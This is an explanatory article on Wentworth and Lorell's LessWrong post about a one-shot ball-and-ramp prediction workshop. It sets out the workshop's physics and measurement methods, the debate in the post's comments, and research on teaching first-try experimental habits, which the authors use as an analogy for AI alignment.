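# Wentworth and Lorell on getting things right on the first try

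## What is the exercise, and how do people do at it?

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, appeared on 19 June 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It describes a workshop in which people had one chance to predict where a ball rolling off a toy ramp would land. Wentworth, who writes on the site as johnswentworth, had run the workshop a few times in the year before the post appeared. The site's editors curated the post, which is how they recommend posts, and it came 45th in the *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, high enough for that year's Best of LessWrong collection.

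Wentworth and Lorell work together on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Most of their research concerns natural abstraction, Wentworth's term in *The Plan* (2025) for, roughly, the idea that some concepts suit the world so well that very different minds will arrive at them. Their joint paper *Natural Latents* (2025) works out part of the mathematics. They use the ball and the ramp as a small example of a one-shot problem, a task in which the first full attempt must succeed because nobody can repair or repeat a failure. They think aligning a powerful AI is the same kind of problem on a large scale.

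### The task and its rules

The exercise uses a metal ball, a cup and a length of Hot Wheels track, the flexible plastic track for toy cars. The track slopes down to the edge of a table, so a ball released at the top flies off the end and falls to the floor. Before Wentworth releases the ball, the participant has to tell him how far from the bottom of the ramp to place the cup so that the ball lands in it.

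Participants may measure whatever they like. They may also ask for partial runs, which test only part of the path, such as rolling the ball down the ramp and stopping it at the bottom, or throwing it through the air. They get only one end-to-end run, from the top of the ramp to the cup or the floor. The rules discourage partial runs that come too close to an end-to-end run, which the current wording puts at more than about half of it. Wentworth wants participants to leave some margin because, in the situation the exercise represents, nobody knows exactly when an AI might "foom" (slang for a sudden, runaway growth in ability). He also promises not to be tricky.

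Physics teachers set almost the same task. In a worksheet from GPB (2020), the public broadcaster in the US state of Georgia, a stuntman plans to roll off a canyon edge inside a giant hamster ball, and students must decide where to put a landing pad that will work only once. They devise their own procedure, using a marble to represent the stuntman, and may roll it off the table only once. SERC's *Two Dimensional Motion and Conservation of Energy*, a lesson plan on a site for science teachers, has students put a coin on the floor where they expect a sphere to land. They get one chance, and most of the grade depends on it. Anyone who has taken a physics course is therefore likely to recognise Wentworth's problem and use the method that worked in class.

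### Alison and Robert

Wentworth and Lorell describe the workshop in two stories based on several real sessions. Wentworth warned in the comments that they had changed or left out some physical details to avoid spoiling the exercise, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Alison expects a twist. She wonders whether the ball is oddly light or the camera angle is misleading, decides these possibilities are too hard to pursue, and starts with ordinary physics. She splits the problem into the roll down the ramp and the flight through the air, and thinks the flight is easy. For the ramp, she lists what to measure. Then she realizes the track might bend and asks Wentworth to poke it, and it does bend. She tells herself that the effect can't be large and that working it out would be unreasonable in a workshop meant to last an hour or so, and she drops the matter.

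She next works on the shape of the ramp, which she approximates as a straight line joined to part of a circle, taking the radius from a frame of video. She then looks up how to do such problems and finds that she never needed the shape. She can use a standard energy calculation to get the ball's exit speed, the speed at which it leaves the ramp, from its drop in height. She gets 3.4 metres per second, which puts the landing point 0.8 metres out. While checking her work, she remembers that some of a rolling ball's energy goes into spinning, and she corrects for that. She finds no arithmetic errors and announces her prediction, but the ball misses the cup completely.

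Robert, a surgeon who barely remembers his physics, also splits the problem into the ramp and the flight, but he tests the flight, which looks like the easy half. He thinks air resistance might matter, so he has Wentworth drop the ball on camera and compares its position in each frame with the textbook formula's prediction. The two match, so he can stop worrying about the flight.

He has more trouble with the ramp, and for a while he has no plan. He reads online that ramp problems come down to an energy calculation, but he doubts that the problems online describe the object in front of him. So he asks for a video of the ball rolling the whole length of the ramp and being stopped at the bottom. After about ten viewings, he is sure that the ramp bends a good deal, while every solution he has found assumes a rigid one. To find out whether the bending matters, he starts measuring the ball's speed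 at several points from the camera's frame rate and the distance the ball covers between frames. Partway through, he realizes that he can measure the speed at the end of the ramp the same way, and that this is all he needs from the ramp. He asks for several more videos, gets fairly consistent measurements, and works out the landing point.

At the last moment, on a hunch that the ball will overshoot, he has the cup moved half an inch further out. The ball goes in, hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which Wentworth counts as a success. The commenter Thane Ruthenis asked what anyone could have sensed to justify moving the cup outwards, and Nicholas Kross, who had taken part in a workshop, said that his own corrections were all in the other direction. The hunch is not explained, but because the ball hits the back of the cup, the extra half inch did help in the story.

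### How often people succeed

Thane Ruthenis also asked how real participants had done. Wentworth put the success rate at about 5–15%, and attributed half of that to people who "basically get lucky". The most notable of these did the simplest possible calculation, made a factor-of-two error, and got an answer that happened to work for the ramp that day. Wentworth described Alison's result, a miss after a careful calculation, as "roughly the median".

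He wrote that estimating the ball's speed from video was the best predictor of success. About half of those who did so hit the cup, but he was recalling only four cases. He described two failures. One group had two speed estimates, one from the video and one from the energy calculation, and averaged them as a compromise between two of its members. The other group had the right general idea but carried it out badly.

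These figures are an organiser's recollections in a comment thread, and they are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. With two hits in four tries, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 93%. Wentworth gave no total for the number of attempts, but his figures allow a rough guess. If half of the successes came from luck, then between 2.5% and 7.5% of attempts succeeded by method. If those were the two video successes, there were somewhere between 27 and 80 attempts in all. Nobody assigned participants to film the ball or not to film it, so some of the advantage of those who filmed may come from being more careful in other ways.

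Luck and method are also hard to separate. Nathaniel Monson, another participant, hit the cup on his first try without analysing any video. He asked to see the ball roll down and be stopped at the end, and noticed that the ramp flexed a lot. He then did the standard calculation, including the energy of rolling, and moved the cup closer to allow for a loss of 10–15%, a figure that "looked good to my physics instincts". He allowed for the bending, which Alison did not, but he guessed the size of the correction.

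Wentworth's report that the ball consistently lands in the same spot matters more than any of the rates. A commenter called Dagon had suspected that even Robert would usually fail, because small differences in the flex of the track or the path of the ball would scatter the landings. If so, a miss would reveal little about the person who made the prediction. Because the ramp is repeatable, the misses come mostly from the predictions, and a participant who measures well needs almost no luck. The figures therefore show that the task is solvable and that most people who try it fail, but not how much better one method is than another.

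### Was the decisive test allowed?

Robert's success depended on rolling the ball all the way down the ramp, which several readers thought the rules forbade. The most popular comment came from a reader called jaspax, who had thought almost at once of measuring the ball's speed at the end of the ramp but dropped the idea because it seemed too close to a full dry run. Jaspax suggested that the lesson was "to first try it and see if someone stops you". Thane Ruthenis pointed out that this is an awkward moral for an exercise about handling dangerous technology. Wentworth answered that the rules explicitly allowed rolling the ball down the ramp and stopping it at the bottom.

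They did, but the next rule made this less clear. SarahNibs quoted the original wording, which discouraged anything "too close to an end-to-end run" without defining the term. She had thought a full roll was allowed but frowned upon, and that she would lose metaphorical points for it. Kaj Sotala had thought "end-to-end" meant from one end of the ramp to the other, so a permitted roll would have to start around the middle. Wentworth thanked him and edited the post. The rule now specifies a run "from top of the ramp to the cup/floor" and counts more than about half of that as "too close".

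The edit settles Sotala's question better than SarahNibs's. With the illustrative numbers from Alison's story, the ball crosses 0.8 metres at 3.4 metres per second, which takes about 0.24 seconds. Even in free fall, it would need about 0.35 seconds to reach that speed from rest. The ramp therefore takes up more than half of the run's time, so one rule gives as an example a roll that the next rule discourages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who came to the post later, still expected to lose points for a full roll. The corresponding step with an AI did not seem especially safe to him, and the roll also "seemed to screen off the actually hard parts of the problem". Snowyiu, another reader, saw no fault in that, since an intelligent person would get round the hard part and still reach the right answer.

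It is unclear how much this confusion lowered the success rate. The complaints came mostly from people reading the post, whereas workshop participants could ask, as Monson did. Wentworth also seems to have been relaxed about the rules in person. When people hunted for loopholes, his policy was to allow whatever made the experiment "cooler/less boring". Participants couldn't put the cup right at the end of the ramp, but he let one replace the ball with a Hot Wheels car, which ran down the track and landed in a hat worn by someone lying on the floor.

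Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, had written the note that curated the post, and he already thought then that a major part of the solution was close to cheating. He returned to the point in a later review of *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*. It would not have occurred to him, he wrote, that a complete run to the end of the ramp was allowed. He had never tried the exercise or used it in his own workshops, which he called probably a mistake, and he thought a repaired version worth running. He listed four possible repairs:

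- Tell participants that some ways of rolling the ball are cheating and some are not, and encourage them to ask which.
- Allow one run from the top of the ramp to the bottom, and as many partial runs as they want. Arnold expected this to make the task too easy for some people, though many would still not think of using the run.
- Award more points the less of the track a participant uses for tests, and none to anyone who hasn't got the ball into the cup within an hour.
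- Find out whether there is a practical way to solve the problem with no full roll at all.

The third repair would replace a vague sense of dishonour with a price, so participants could decide whether the information was worth paying for. The fourth is an open question about the physics. Arnold once asked Wentworth about it, and Wentworth replied, "I dunno that does seem way harder."

In the SERC lesson plan, students spend the first day working out what fraction of the ball's potential energy at the top of the ramp turns into forward motion at the bottom. On the second day, the teacher changes the height of the ramp, and the students use the same fraction to predict where the ball will land. Someone facing Wentworth's track could try this approach by releasing the ball from low on the ramp, measuring its exit speed on video, and applying the resulting fraction to a release from the top.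 No test would come near half of a full run. But the prediction would be good only if the fraction stayed the same when the ball started higher and moved faster, and it may not on a track that bends under the ball.

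## Why does the textbook calculation miss?

Alison's prediction depends on two heights: the ball's drop along the ramp, written Δh₁, and its fall from the end of the ramp to the floor, Δh₂. She uses the rigid-ramp calculation, which assumes that the ramp does not bend and that the ball loses no energy on the way down. The energy of the drop then all becomes energy of motion, so mgΔh₁ = ½mv², where m is the ball's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the exit speed. The mass cancels, and Wentworth and Lorell show her reaching these results:

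- Exit speed: v = √(2gΔh₁) = 3.4 m/s
- Fall time: t = √(2Δh₂/g)
- Landing distance: vt = 2√(Δh₁Δh₂) = 0.8 m

Wentworth and Lorell don't state the heights, but the results imply that the ramp drops about 0.59 m and ends about 0.27 m above the floor. The second figure is low for a table, which fits Wentworth's warning that he and Lorell had altered some details. The inferred heights are still good enough to show how much each omission matters.

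### The energy that goes into spin

A rolling ball spins as it moves forward, and the spin takes energy. For a solid sphere that rolls without slipping, the forward motion has energy ½mv² and the spin has another ⅕mv². Spin accounts for 2/7 of the total, or 29%, whatever the ball's size or mass. Setting mgΔh₁ equal to the sum of the two gives v = √(10gΔh₁/7), which is about 2.9 m/s on Alison's ramp. The landing distance falls from 0.80 m to about 0.68 m.

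Jim Pivarski, a commenter who had majored in physics about 30 years earlier, thought the ball's rotation was too small to matter. Another reader, who posts as Measure, did the algebra and found that rotation takes 29% of the kinetic energy. Pivarski accepted the correction and said he had been imagining less than about 5%. He added that ignoring spin would overstate the ball's forward energy by almost a third. The overstatement is 40%, because forward motion gets only five-sevenths of the total.

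Spin can't explain Alison's miss, though, because she corrected for it. Something else must have moved the landing point, and the shift need not have been large. If the cup is 8 cm across at the mouth and the ball is 2.5 cm across, a ball aimed at the middle can be off by a little under 3 cm in either direction and still drop in cleanly. On this ramp, an unexplained energy loss of about 8% would use up that margin.

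### What the track does to the ball

Measure guessed that the top of the ramp was so steep that the ball slid instead of rolling, which would give it less spin and make it leave the ramp faster than Alison calculated. After doing the algebra, Measure was less sure, because a ball that has settled into rolling by the end of the ramp has the usual 2/7 of its energy in spin, even if it slid earlier. It also leaves more slowly than calculated, because friction during the slide turned some of its energy into heat. Slipping can therefore move the landing point either way, depending on whether the ball is still sliding when it leaves the ramp.

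The cross-section of the track matters too. Hot Wheels track has raised edges, and a ball too wide to fit between them rides on top, so it rolls on a smaller radius than its own and spins faster at the same forward speed. In *Rolling Down a Wide Gutter*, a classroom demonstration, two balls start down sloping gutters together, and the one in the wider gutter arrives much later. UC Santa Barbara's *Loop-the-loop*, a set of lecture demonstration notes, works out the correction for a plastic ball of 25 mm radius that rolls on a radius of about 22 mm. With the same proportions, Alison's ball would land about another 2.5 cm shorter. Even with this correction, the Santa Barbara plastic ball needed a release point about 11% higher than calculated, which the notes attribute to friction. A steel ball slid more and lost more energy.

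The track also bent, which Alison noticed and dismissed. Readers disagreed about the effect. Tao Lin feared that such a long unsupported span would flex and absorb energy, and Pivarski thought this was the biggest effect. StrangeHash, who posted a worked attempt, expected the track to spring back and return the energy to the ball, as long as the bending was mostly elastic.

Both are physically possible, and which is closer to the truth depends on the material. Louhghalam, Akbarian and Ulm (2013), in *Flügge's Conjecture*, analysed the same question for a tyre rolling over a road that gives slightly under its weight. If the road is perfectly elastic, the tyre sits at the bottom of the dip it makes and loses no energy to the road. If the road dissipates energy as it deforms, the dip lags behind the tyre, so the tyre is always climbing a slight slope. A plastic track probably behaves more like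 the second road. It is also short, so it may still be shaking when the ball leaves, and the ball never recovers the energy in that shaking.

An experiment on a stiffer track suggests that the loss can be substantial. Brewer (2021), in *Jerk causes energy loss on the loop-the-loop*, describes how the physics teachers Toby Dittrich and Karl Mamola filmed a ball on an aluminium track with a vertical loop. By their simple calculation, the ball should have completed the loop from a height of 58 cm, but it needed 91 cm. The largest loss, a fifth of the ball's initial energy, occurred where the straight track met the loop. The force between the ball and the track changed there almost instantly by a factor of nearly ten, and deforming the track took energy from the ball.

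Wentworth's ramp has no loop, so the force should change more gradually, though the plastic also bends more easily. The result is relevant to Alison's decision that she didn't need the shape of the ramp. She was right for a ramp without losses, but if the ball loses energy on a sudden curve, the shape matters.

The table shows how these effects would change Alison's prediction. Each row after the second differs in one way from the case of a ball rolling on a rigid ramp.

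| Assumption | Exit speed | Landing distance |
|---|---|---|
| No spin, no losses | 3.40 m/s | 0.80 m |
| Rolling, no losses | 2.87 m/s | 0.68 m |
| Rolling on the track's edges | 2.76 m/s | 0.65 m |
| 10% of energy lost | 2.73 m/s | 0.64 m |
| 15% of energy lost | 2.65 m/s | 0.62 m |
| 20% of energy lost | 2.57 m/s | 0.60 m |

A loss of 10–15% moves the landing point by about 3.5–5 cm, more than the assumed cup allows. That is less than half the effect of spin, but Alison had already dealt with spin. Several of these effects probably act together, and nobody in the thread reported measuring them separately. Wentworth and Lorell are also unsure of the cause. Their narrator says Alison was wrong to think the bending had little effect, but later admits, "I don't even know if the bending was actually the main issue".

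Nathaniel Monson, who hit the cup without analysing any video, allowed for all of this by guessing a loss of 10–15%. He didn't specify in his comment whether he meant energy or distance. On Alison's ramp, taking 10–15% off the distance would move the cup 7–10 cm, about twice as far as taking it off the energy. His success shows that a good guess can be enough, but others can't learn from it what number to guess.

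### Measuring the exit speed instead

Robert avoids the guess by measuring the exit speed from video. He multiplies the distance the ball moves between frames by the number of frames per second. The landing distance is then v√(2Δh₂/g), where v is the measured speed, so the calculation no longer uses the height of the ramp.

This works because the track can't affect the ball once it is in the air. Slipping, friction and bending change the landing point only by changing the ball's velocity as it leaves the track. Measuring that velocity at the end of the ramp therefore includes all of them, along with any effect that nobody has thought of. The filmed roll has to match the final one, so the ball has to start from the same place, with the track in the same position. Spin could still curve the path of a very light ball in flight, but it would hardly affect a metal one over so short a distance.

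The method is less precise when the ball moves only a short distance between readings. At 2.9 m/s, the ball moves about 9.6 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, and 1.2 cm at 240. If each reading of its position is off by about 2 mm, the distance between two readings is off by about 2.8 mm, because both errors contribute. At 30 frames per second, this gives an error of 3% in the speed, or 2 cm in the landing point. At 240, two neighbouring frames give an error of about 24% in the speed, or 16 cm in the landing point, which is too large for the prediction to be useful.

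The faster camera is still better if Robert uses more of its frames. Nine consecutive frames at 240 per second cover the same 9.6 cm, and fitting a straight line through all nine positions reduces the error to about 2%, or 1.5 cm. The images are also sharper. At 30 frames per second, the shutter can stay open long enough to smear the ball across several centimetres, in which case 2 mm is optimistic. Averaging videos of four rolls also halves the random error.

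Hart and Kuzyk (2020), in *Collecting data with a Mobile Phone*, had the same problem when they filmed a game of pool. Their cue ball moved only about 5 pixels per frame at its fastest, so speeds calculated from neighbouring frames scattered by almost 30%. Fitting a curve through many positions gave a starting speed of 1.89 m/s, with an uncertainty of about 2%. They also filmed a clock and found that a phone set to 240 frames per second had recorded only 120. Someone who trusted that setting when filming Alison's ramp would calculate twice the true speed and put the cup more than half a metre too far out.

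More frames can't correct an error of that kind. In *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026) filmed ten drops of a ball at 120 frames per second, then discarded frames to imitate slower cameras. Their estimates of gravity scattered by 0.22 m/s² at the full rate and 0.38 m/s² at 30 frames per second. The average was slightly closer to the accepted value at 30, but with only ten drops, that difference could easily be due to chance. Their pendulum measurements are better evidence. They came out about 1.2% too high at every frame rate, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the length of the string or the scale of the picture.

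For Robert, the scale is the more likely source of error. If the camera is 2 m from the track and the ruler is 10 cm behind the track, the ruler looks about 5% too small. The calculated speed is then about 5% too high, and he would place the cup more than 3 cm too far out, which is enough to miss. But the filmed drop that Robert used to rule out air resistance would also reveal a wrong frame rate, and a wrong scale if he left the ruler and camera in place.

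The workshop group that averaged its video speed with its calculated speed may have made a good measurement worse. If the track had taken 15% of the energy and the calculation included spin, the average would put the cup about 2.5 cm too far out, even if the video speed were exactly right. If the calculation left out spin, the error would be about 9 cm.

Physics teachers have used measured speeds for this purpose for years. In a laboratory exercise from Vernier, which makes classroom sensors, students time a ball with two photogates (sensors that detect when something crosses a light beam) and predict where it will hit the floor, allowing for the variation between trials. Georgia Public Broadcasting gives its students only a timer and a metre stick, but lets them measure anything they like while the marble is still on the table. University of Maryland PERG's *There's no such thing as a free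 launch (Part 1)* (2006) forbids any launch through the air, and suggests that students use the uncertainty in their measurements to mark a target area instead of a single point.

### What the speed leaves out

Where the ball lands depends on its direction as well as its speed. Okafor (2003), in *Conservation of Energy & Rotational Dynamics*, has students compare the calculated speed of a ball with a photogate reading and with the speed implied by its landing point. The ball leaves a sloping ramp, so they have to split its velocity into horizontal and vertical parts. Alison assumes that her ball leaves horizontally. If the end of a flexible track drooped by 5°, the ball would land about 7 cm short of her corrected prediction, even with no loss of energy. A video from the side would show the droop to anyone who looked for it.

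Even someone who measures the exit speed perfectly also has to allow for the height of the cup. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that a ball on course for the right spot on the floor may hit the side of the cup on the way down. With a cup 10 cm tall, Alison's rolling ball would reach the level of the rim 0.54 m from the ramp, 14 cm before the point where it would reach the floor. The effect is this large partly because the inferred ramp end is so low, but a higher table would not remove it. Monson mentioned in his comment calculating where to put the lip of the cup, so he seems to have allowed for this.

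## Which habits does the post recommend, and what supports them?

Robert discovers that he can measure the exit speed while trying to find out whether the bending matters. Wentworth and Lorell don't attribute this to luck. When Alison later wonders whether she simply didn't try hard enough, their narrator replies that she needed a different kind of effort, not more of it. Most of the post's advice describes that kind of effort.

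### Testing the parts

The narrator compares the exercise to writing code that has to work the first time it runs. A programmer in that position should assume that the code has more than one bug. Alison finds a real mistake when she remembers the ball's spin, but she then treats the calculation as finished, and her last check is for arithmetic errors. Rereading a calculation can catch a slip in the algebra or a forgotten term, but it can't show that the ramp isn't rigid.

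The alternative is to compare each number the prediction relies on with a measurement, even the numbers that seem reliable. Alison calls the flight through the air easy and never tests it. She is right, but the narrator asks how she would have noticed if she had been wrong. Robert filmed a drop, so he would have noticed. The commenter A_Raybould wondered how the exercise would go with a ping-pong ball, which air resistance slows much more than a steel one. With that ball, the filmed drop would also have exposed a second error in Alison's method.

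A part that works in one place may also fail in another. One commenter guessed that someone who had landed the ball 100 times out of 100 in a laboratory would still have at least a 10% chance of missing after moving the equipment to the demonstration. Wentworth agreed and said that someone with Robert's mindset would test the parts again there.

### Following up what looks odd

Alison notices the bend early and decides that it can't matter much. Robert doesn't know whether it matters either, but he takes that as a reason to find out. Just before that, he doubts that the physics problems online describe the ramp in front of him, a moment Thane Ruthenis singled out as particularly important. Ruthenis argued that shortcuts come from experience with familiar problems, so there is no reason to expect them to work in an unfamiliar one. That goes a little too far, since the textbook formula for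 a falling ball also came from familiar problems, and it worked. Robert couldn't have known in advance which formula would carry over, so he had to check.

Alison excused ignoring the bend by saying that nobody would expect her to calculate it in an hour-long workshop. Jim Pivarski objected that she was using the puzzle-setter's intentions as data. That can work in a video game or an exam, where somebody has made sure that the problem is solvable, but "Nature doesn't care how easy or hard a problem is." Alison makes the mistake in both directions, first thinking that there must be a twist, or Wentworth wouldn't have set the problem, and finally telling herself that if the problem is at all reasonable, she has the answer. Another commenter, NickH, partly defended her, writing that her approach would almost certainly be the best way to get a good grade in a high school physics exam.

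Physics teachers see the same habit in their laboratories. In *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021) recorded seven groups of Cornell students measuring the acceleration of balls in flight. The students had to evaluate two models, one with only gravity and one that added air drag. Neither fits a beach ball, because the surrounding air also pushes it upwards, and the instructors hoped that students would notice. Four groups tried to make sense of the mismatch. The other three mostly treated the session as confirming a known result or completing the steps required to finish the assignment. Seven groups in one session are too few to show how common this is, but the three groups' behaviour is very like Alison's.

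Expecting the textbook answer can sometimes help, though. In *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab*, Descamps, Jeon and colleagues (2024) analysed a session in which that expectation led students to develop their own ideas, measures and apparatus. When an expected result doesn't appear, students may start troubleshooting. Alison's belief in a rigid ramp could have helped her in the same way if she had measured anything that could contradict it.

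### Working on the right quantity

The narrator points out that Alison's own equations implied she needed only the ball's velocity as it left the ramp. She could have stopped there and asked how to measure it. Instead she spends her time on the shape of the track, which she turns out not to need. The narrator calls this "streetlamping", after the story of someone who looks for a lost coin under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is usually called the streetlight effect, and it means putting effort where one already knows how to work instead of where the answer lies. For someone who knows the mathematics, solving an equation is less work than measuring speed from pixels, which helps explain Alison's choice.

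Raymond Arnold, who curated the post, has caught himself doing the same thing. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), he describes working on a problem from the puzzle book *Thinking Physics*. He tried several approaches, built models and made estimates, which all felt productive, but he got the wrong answer. His study partner relied more on thought experiments and got the right one. Arnold has found that working backwards from the goal is often faster in puzzle games. In the ramp problem, that means starting with the cup's position, which depends on the fall time and the exit speed. Only the exit speed is hard to get. Someone who starts at the top of the ramp encounters the slope, the curve and the friction first.

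This is probably the hardest of the habits to follow on demand. The commenter jmh agreed that the trick was to put all the complexity in a black box and measure what comes out, but thought that seeing how to divide up a messy problem still took some "magic". The ramp is a fairly easy example, because any introductory textbook shows where to divide the problem.

### A hunch and a compromise

Robert's last-minute decision to move the cup half an inch further out is harder to defend. The narrator calls such gut adjustments "a good idea more often than not". Thane Ruthenis and Nicholas Kross both thought a correction should move the cup closer instead. Kross kept adding terms to his energy equations that reduced the ball's calculated speed. Those terms don't apply to Robert, because his measured speed already includes every loss on the track. Ruthenis worried that the ball would hit the outside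 of the cup on its way down, and that does apply to Robert, unless he had already allowed for the cup's height.

Wentworth and Lorell give no reason for moving the cup outwards, though there are possible ones. If Robert measured the speed over the last stretch of track while the ball was still speeding up, his figure would be slightly too low, and an error of about 2% would account for the half inch. Even so, one success in a partly altered story can't show that hunches usually help.

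In the comments, Nathaniel Monson used his physics intuition to make a correction that worked, while Pivarski relied on his and wrongly judged the ball's spin to be negligible. Pivarski concluded that what physicists call intuition is practice on similar problems, so someone who relies on it isn't really making a first try. On that view, a hunch is worth about as much as the experience behind it. Robert had little experience of physics, but he had watched this ball roll down this ramp many times.

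The mistake made by the group that averaged its measured and calculated speeds is easier to identify. Averaging helps when two estimates have random errors, because the errors partly cancel. But a calculation that ignores energy losses always gives a speed that is too high, and averaging it with an accurate measurement only halves the error. If the calculated speed is 8% too high, the average is 4% too high.

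Real measurements have errors too, so averaging can still help if the calculation is nearly right. Suppose the measurement has a typical random error s and the calculation is always too high by b. The mean squared error is s² for the measurement alone and (s² + b²)/4 for the average, so the average is better only if b is less than √3 times s. If the measurement is good to about 3%, the calculation must be within about 5% for averaging to help. If the track took 15% of the ball's energy, the calculation would be more than 8% too high.

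Ruthenis thought that averaging incompatible models was fine for setting betting odds, but that someone making a plan had to decide which model was right or prepare for both. The cup can stand in only one place, and averaging may put it where neither model predicts the ball will land. Averaging also hides a sign that something is wrong. If the two speeds differ by more than measurement error can explain, at least one of them rests on a false assumption, and the group still had time to look for it.

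Holmes, Kumar and Bonn (2017), in *Toolboxes and handing students a hammer*, studied a similar choice between averaging results and comparing them. Their students measured the refractive index of a piece of plexiglass, about 1.48, in three ways. Many misread a protractor and got a value near 2, and many got about 1.4 from another method for a subtler reason. Averaging 2, 1.4 and an accurate third value gives about 1.6, while comparing the three immediately shows that something is wrong. Students who had just done a half-hour activity on weighted averages were more likely to average their results, and less likely to compare them, than students who had done the activity in an earlier session. The classes came from different years, so the timing may not explain the whole difference. Wentworth's group averaged to settle a disagreement, but it also lost the evidence that something was wrong.

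### Finding the failed assumption

After her miss, Alison suspects that the problem has no solution. Wentworth (2024), in *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 2*, imagines a physics class that jumps to an even larger conclusion. The students calculate that a pendulum will take about 3.6 seconds to swing back and forth. When the stand tips over and the pendulum falls on the floor, they argue that this is strong evidence against Newtonian mechanics. Their professor replies that the prediction came from many laws and assumptions, and asks which of them failed. The students check and find that gravity was as strong as they had assumed and force still equalled mass times acceleration, but the top of the string had moved and the string hadn't stayed straight.

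Wentworth calls these separate pieces of a theory "gears", and his professor mentions the ball and the ramp as another case where a sound theory gives a wrong prediction. Alison's prediction also has gears: the formula for a falling ball, a level exit, a rigid track, rolling without slipping, and no lost energy. Measuring the ball's speed at the end of the ramp helps locate the fault. If the ball is slower than calculated, the fault is in the ramp, and if the speed is right but the ball still misses, the fault is in its direction or its flight. The students can make their checks after the pendulum has fallen, but a one-shot problem requires checks beforehand, which a theory with separate parts makes possible.

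A student objects that it is easy to decide which parts to blame after seeing the result. The professor answers that the prediction always included an unstated fallback. If it failed, one or a few of the assumptions were probably wrong, and the geometry was more likely to be wrong than the laws of motion. A commenter thought the puzzle was artificial, since any normal student would agree beforehand that a fallen stand proves nothing about the period. Another doubted that people can list the parts that make up their own beliefs, because they aren't conscious of most of those parts.

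The second comment identifies a limit of the method. Alison could question the assumption of a rigid track only because it had occurred to her that the track might bend. This limit is also a good reason to measure the exit speed, which doesn't require listing assumptions.

### Is first-try success a skill?

Wentworth thinks people often conclude that something can't be done after they and others fail at it, when it can be done with a rare set of skills. He thinks this is often true of getting technical things right on the first try. He says luck explains half of the workshop's few successes, so the workshop can't settle whether he is right. He also cites the Manhattan Project, which Lorell had looked up. They were fairly sure that its bomb had worked on the first full live test.

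They were right. The first plutonium bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later, the United States dropped a simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having done a full live test of it, as another commenter pointed out.

Richard Korzekwa added that a full rehearsal, with another material in place of the plutonium, had come before Trinity. The rehearsal, held two days before the real test, was meant to check whether the explosives would compress the core enough, but the measurements seemed to show that the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the night and found that a perfect implosion would have given the same readings. A partial test is useful only if success and failure would give different results, so the team had to rely on its many earlier tests of the explosives and detonators.

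Trinity is a good example of testing the parts, but it is weak evidence for a rare personal skill, because a very large organisation did the work. It also wasn't strictly a one-shot problem, because the team could have tried again after a failure, although it would have lost scarce plutonium and time. The team had even ordered a steel vessel weighing more than 200 tons to save the plutonium from a failed explosion, but didn't use the vessel.

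The counterexample in the comments was Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. They had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, as practically inert. Fast neutrons in the explosion broke it apart and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, causing harm that later tests couldn't undo.

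The error was much like Alison's, an untested assumption about a part that looked ordinary. The commenter thought the assumption was practically untestable, because in the early 1950s fusion conditions existed mostly inside exploding bombs. But splitting lithium-7 takes only fast neutrons, which accelerators of the time could supply, so a laboratory experiment could in principle have revealed the problem. Los Alamos designed both the Trinity bomb and the Castle Bravo bomb. Two cases that commenters happened to raise are weak evidence, but they fit the advice to test every part better than the idea of a general talent for first tries.

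### Can people learn the habits?

The best evidence that such habits can be taught comes from Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*. They told about 130 students in a first-year physics laboratory to keep comparing their measurements with each other and with models, and to decide what to do about any disagreement. They gradually withdrew these instructions during the course. The comparison group was the previous year's class, which did the same experiments without the instructions.

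After the instructions stopped, the trained students were 12 times as likely as the comparison group to propose or make improvements to their methods, and four times as likely to identify and explain a limitation of a model. In a different laboratory course the next year, 40% of the trained students explained why a model had failed, compared with 10% of the comparison group. However, only about a third of the students went on to that course, and its instructions hinted at the problem. The habits are similar to Robert's, but these students could improve their measurements and try again, so the study doesn't measure success on a first attempt.

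More recent work adds some support. Markert, Verostek and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-like, not cure-all*, cite numerous studies in which labs built around real experimental practice improved students' skills and attitudes more than traditional labs did. In their own comparison, students who used muon detectors, which are relevant to current particle physics, did no better on a critical thinking test than students who used ordinary classroom equipment. A toy ramp may therefore be as good for practice as something that looks more like research. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report that a college class greatly reduced some decision-making biases for at least 16 months.

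Teachers and readers have come up with similar exercises. *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) describes courses at three universities in which students time a pendulum carefully enough to see that a wider swing takes slightly longer, which the standard formula doesn't allow for. In *The Projectile Motion Challenge* (2025), a talk for physics teachers, students investigate how the height of a ramp affects a ball's range, then must put a cup where the ball will be partway through its flight. The LessWrong reader philh suggested predicting how long a marble will take to go through a marble run, or where a toy car with a sail will stop in front of a fan. He thought it very important that the apparatus give repeatable results, as Wentworth's ramp does.

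Arnold's *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and “Baba is You”* (2024) uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. People look at a level and write a complete plan before they touch the controls. For each step, they also write down how likely it is to work and what might surprise them. When Arnold published the exercise, he had tried it on about six people and didn't know whether the skill would transfer to the work he cared about.

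Arnold also ran the exercise with three junior alignment researchers. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All nine predictions they made this way were wrong. If the probabilities had been sound and the attempts independent, that would happen about one time in 40,000. The attempts weren't independent, since one misunderstanding could spoil several in a row, but the researchers were clearly overconfident. Alison reasons in much the same way when she needs the bend to be unimportant. A later group that included more experienced people seemed to do better, and one of them made a correct plan on the first try.

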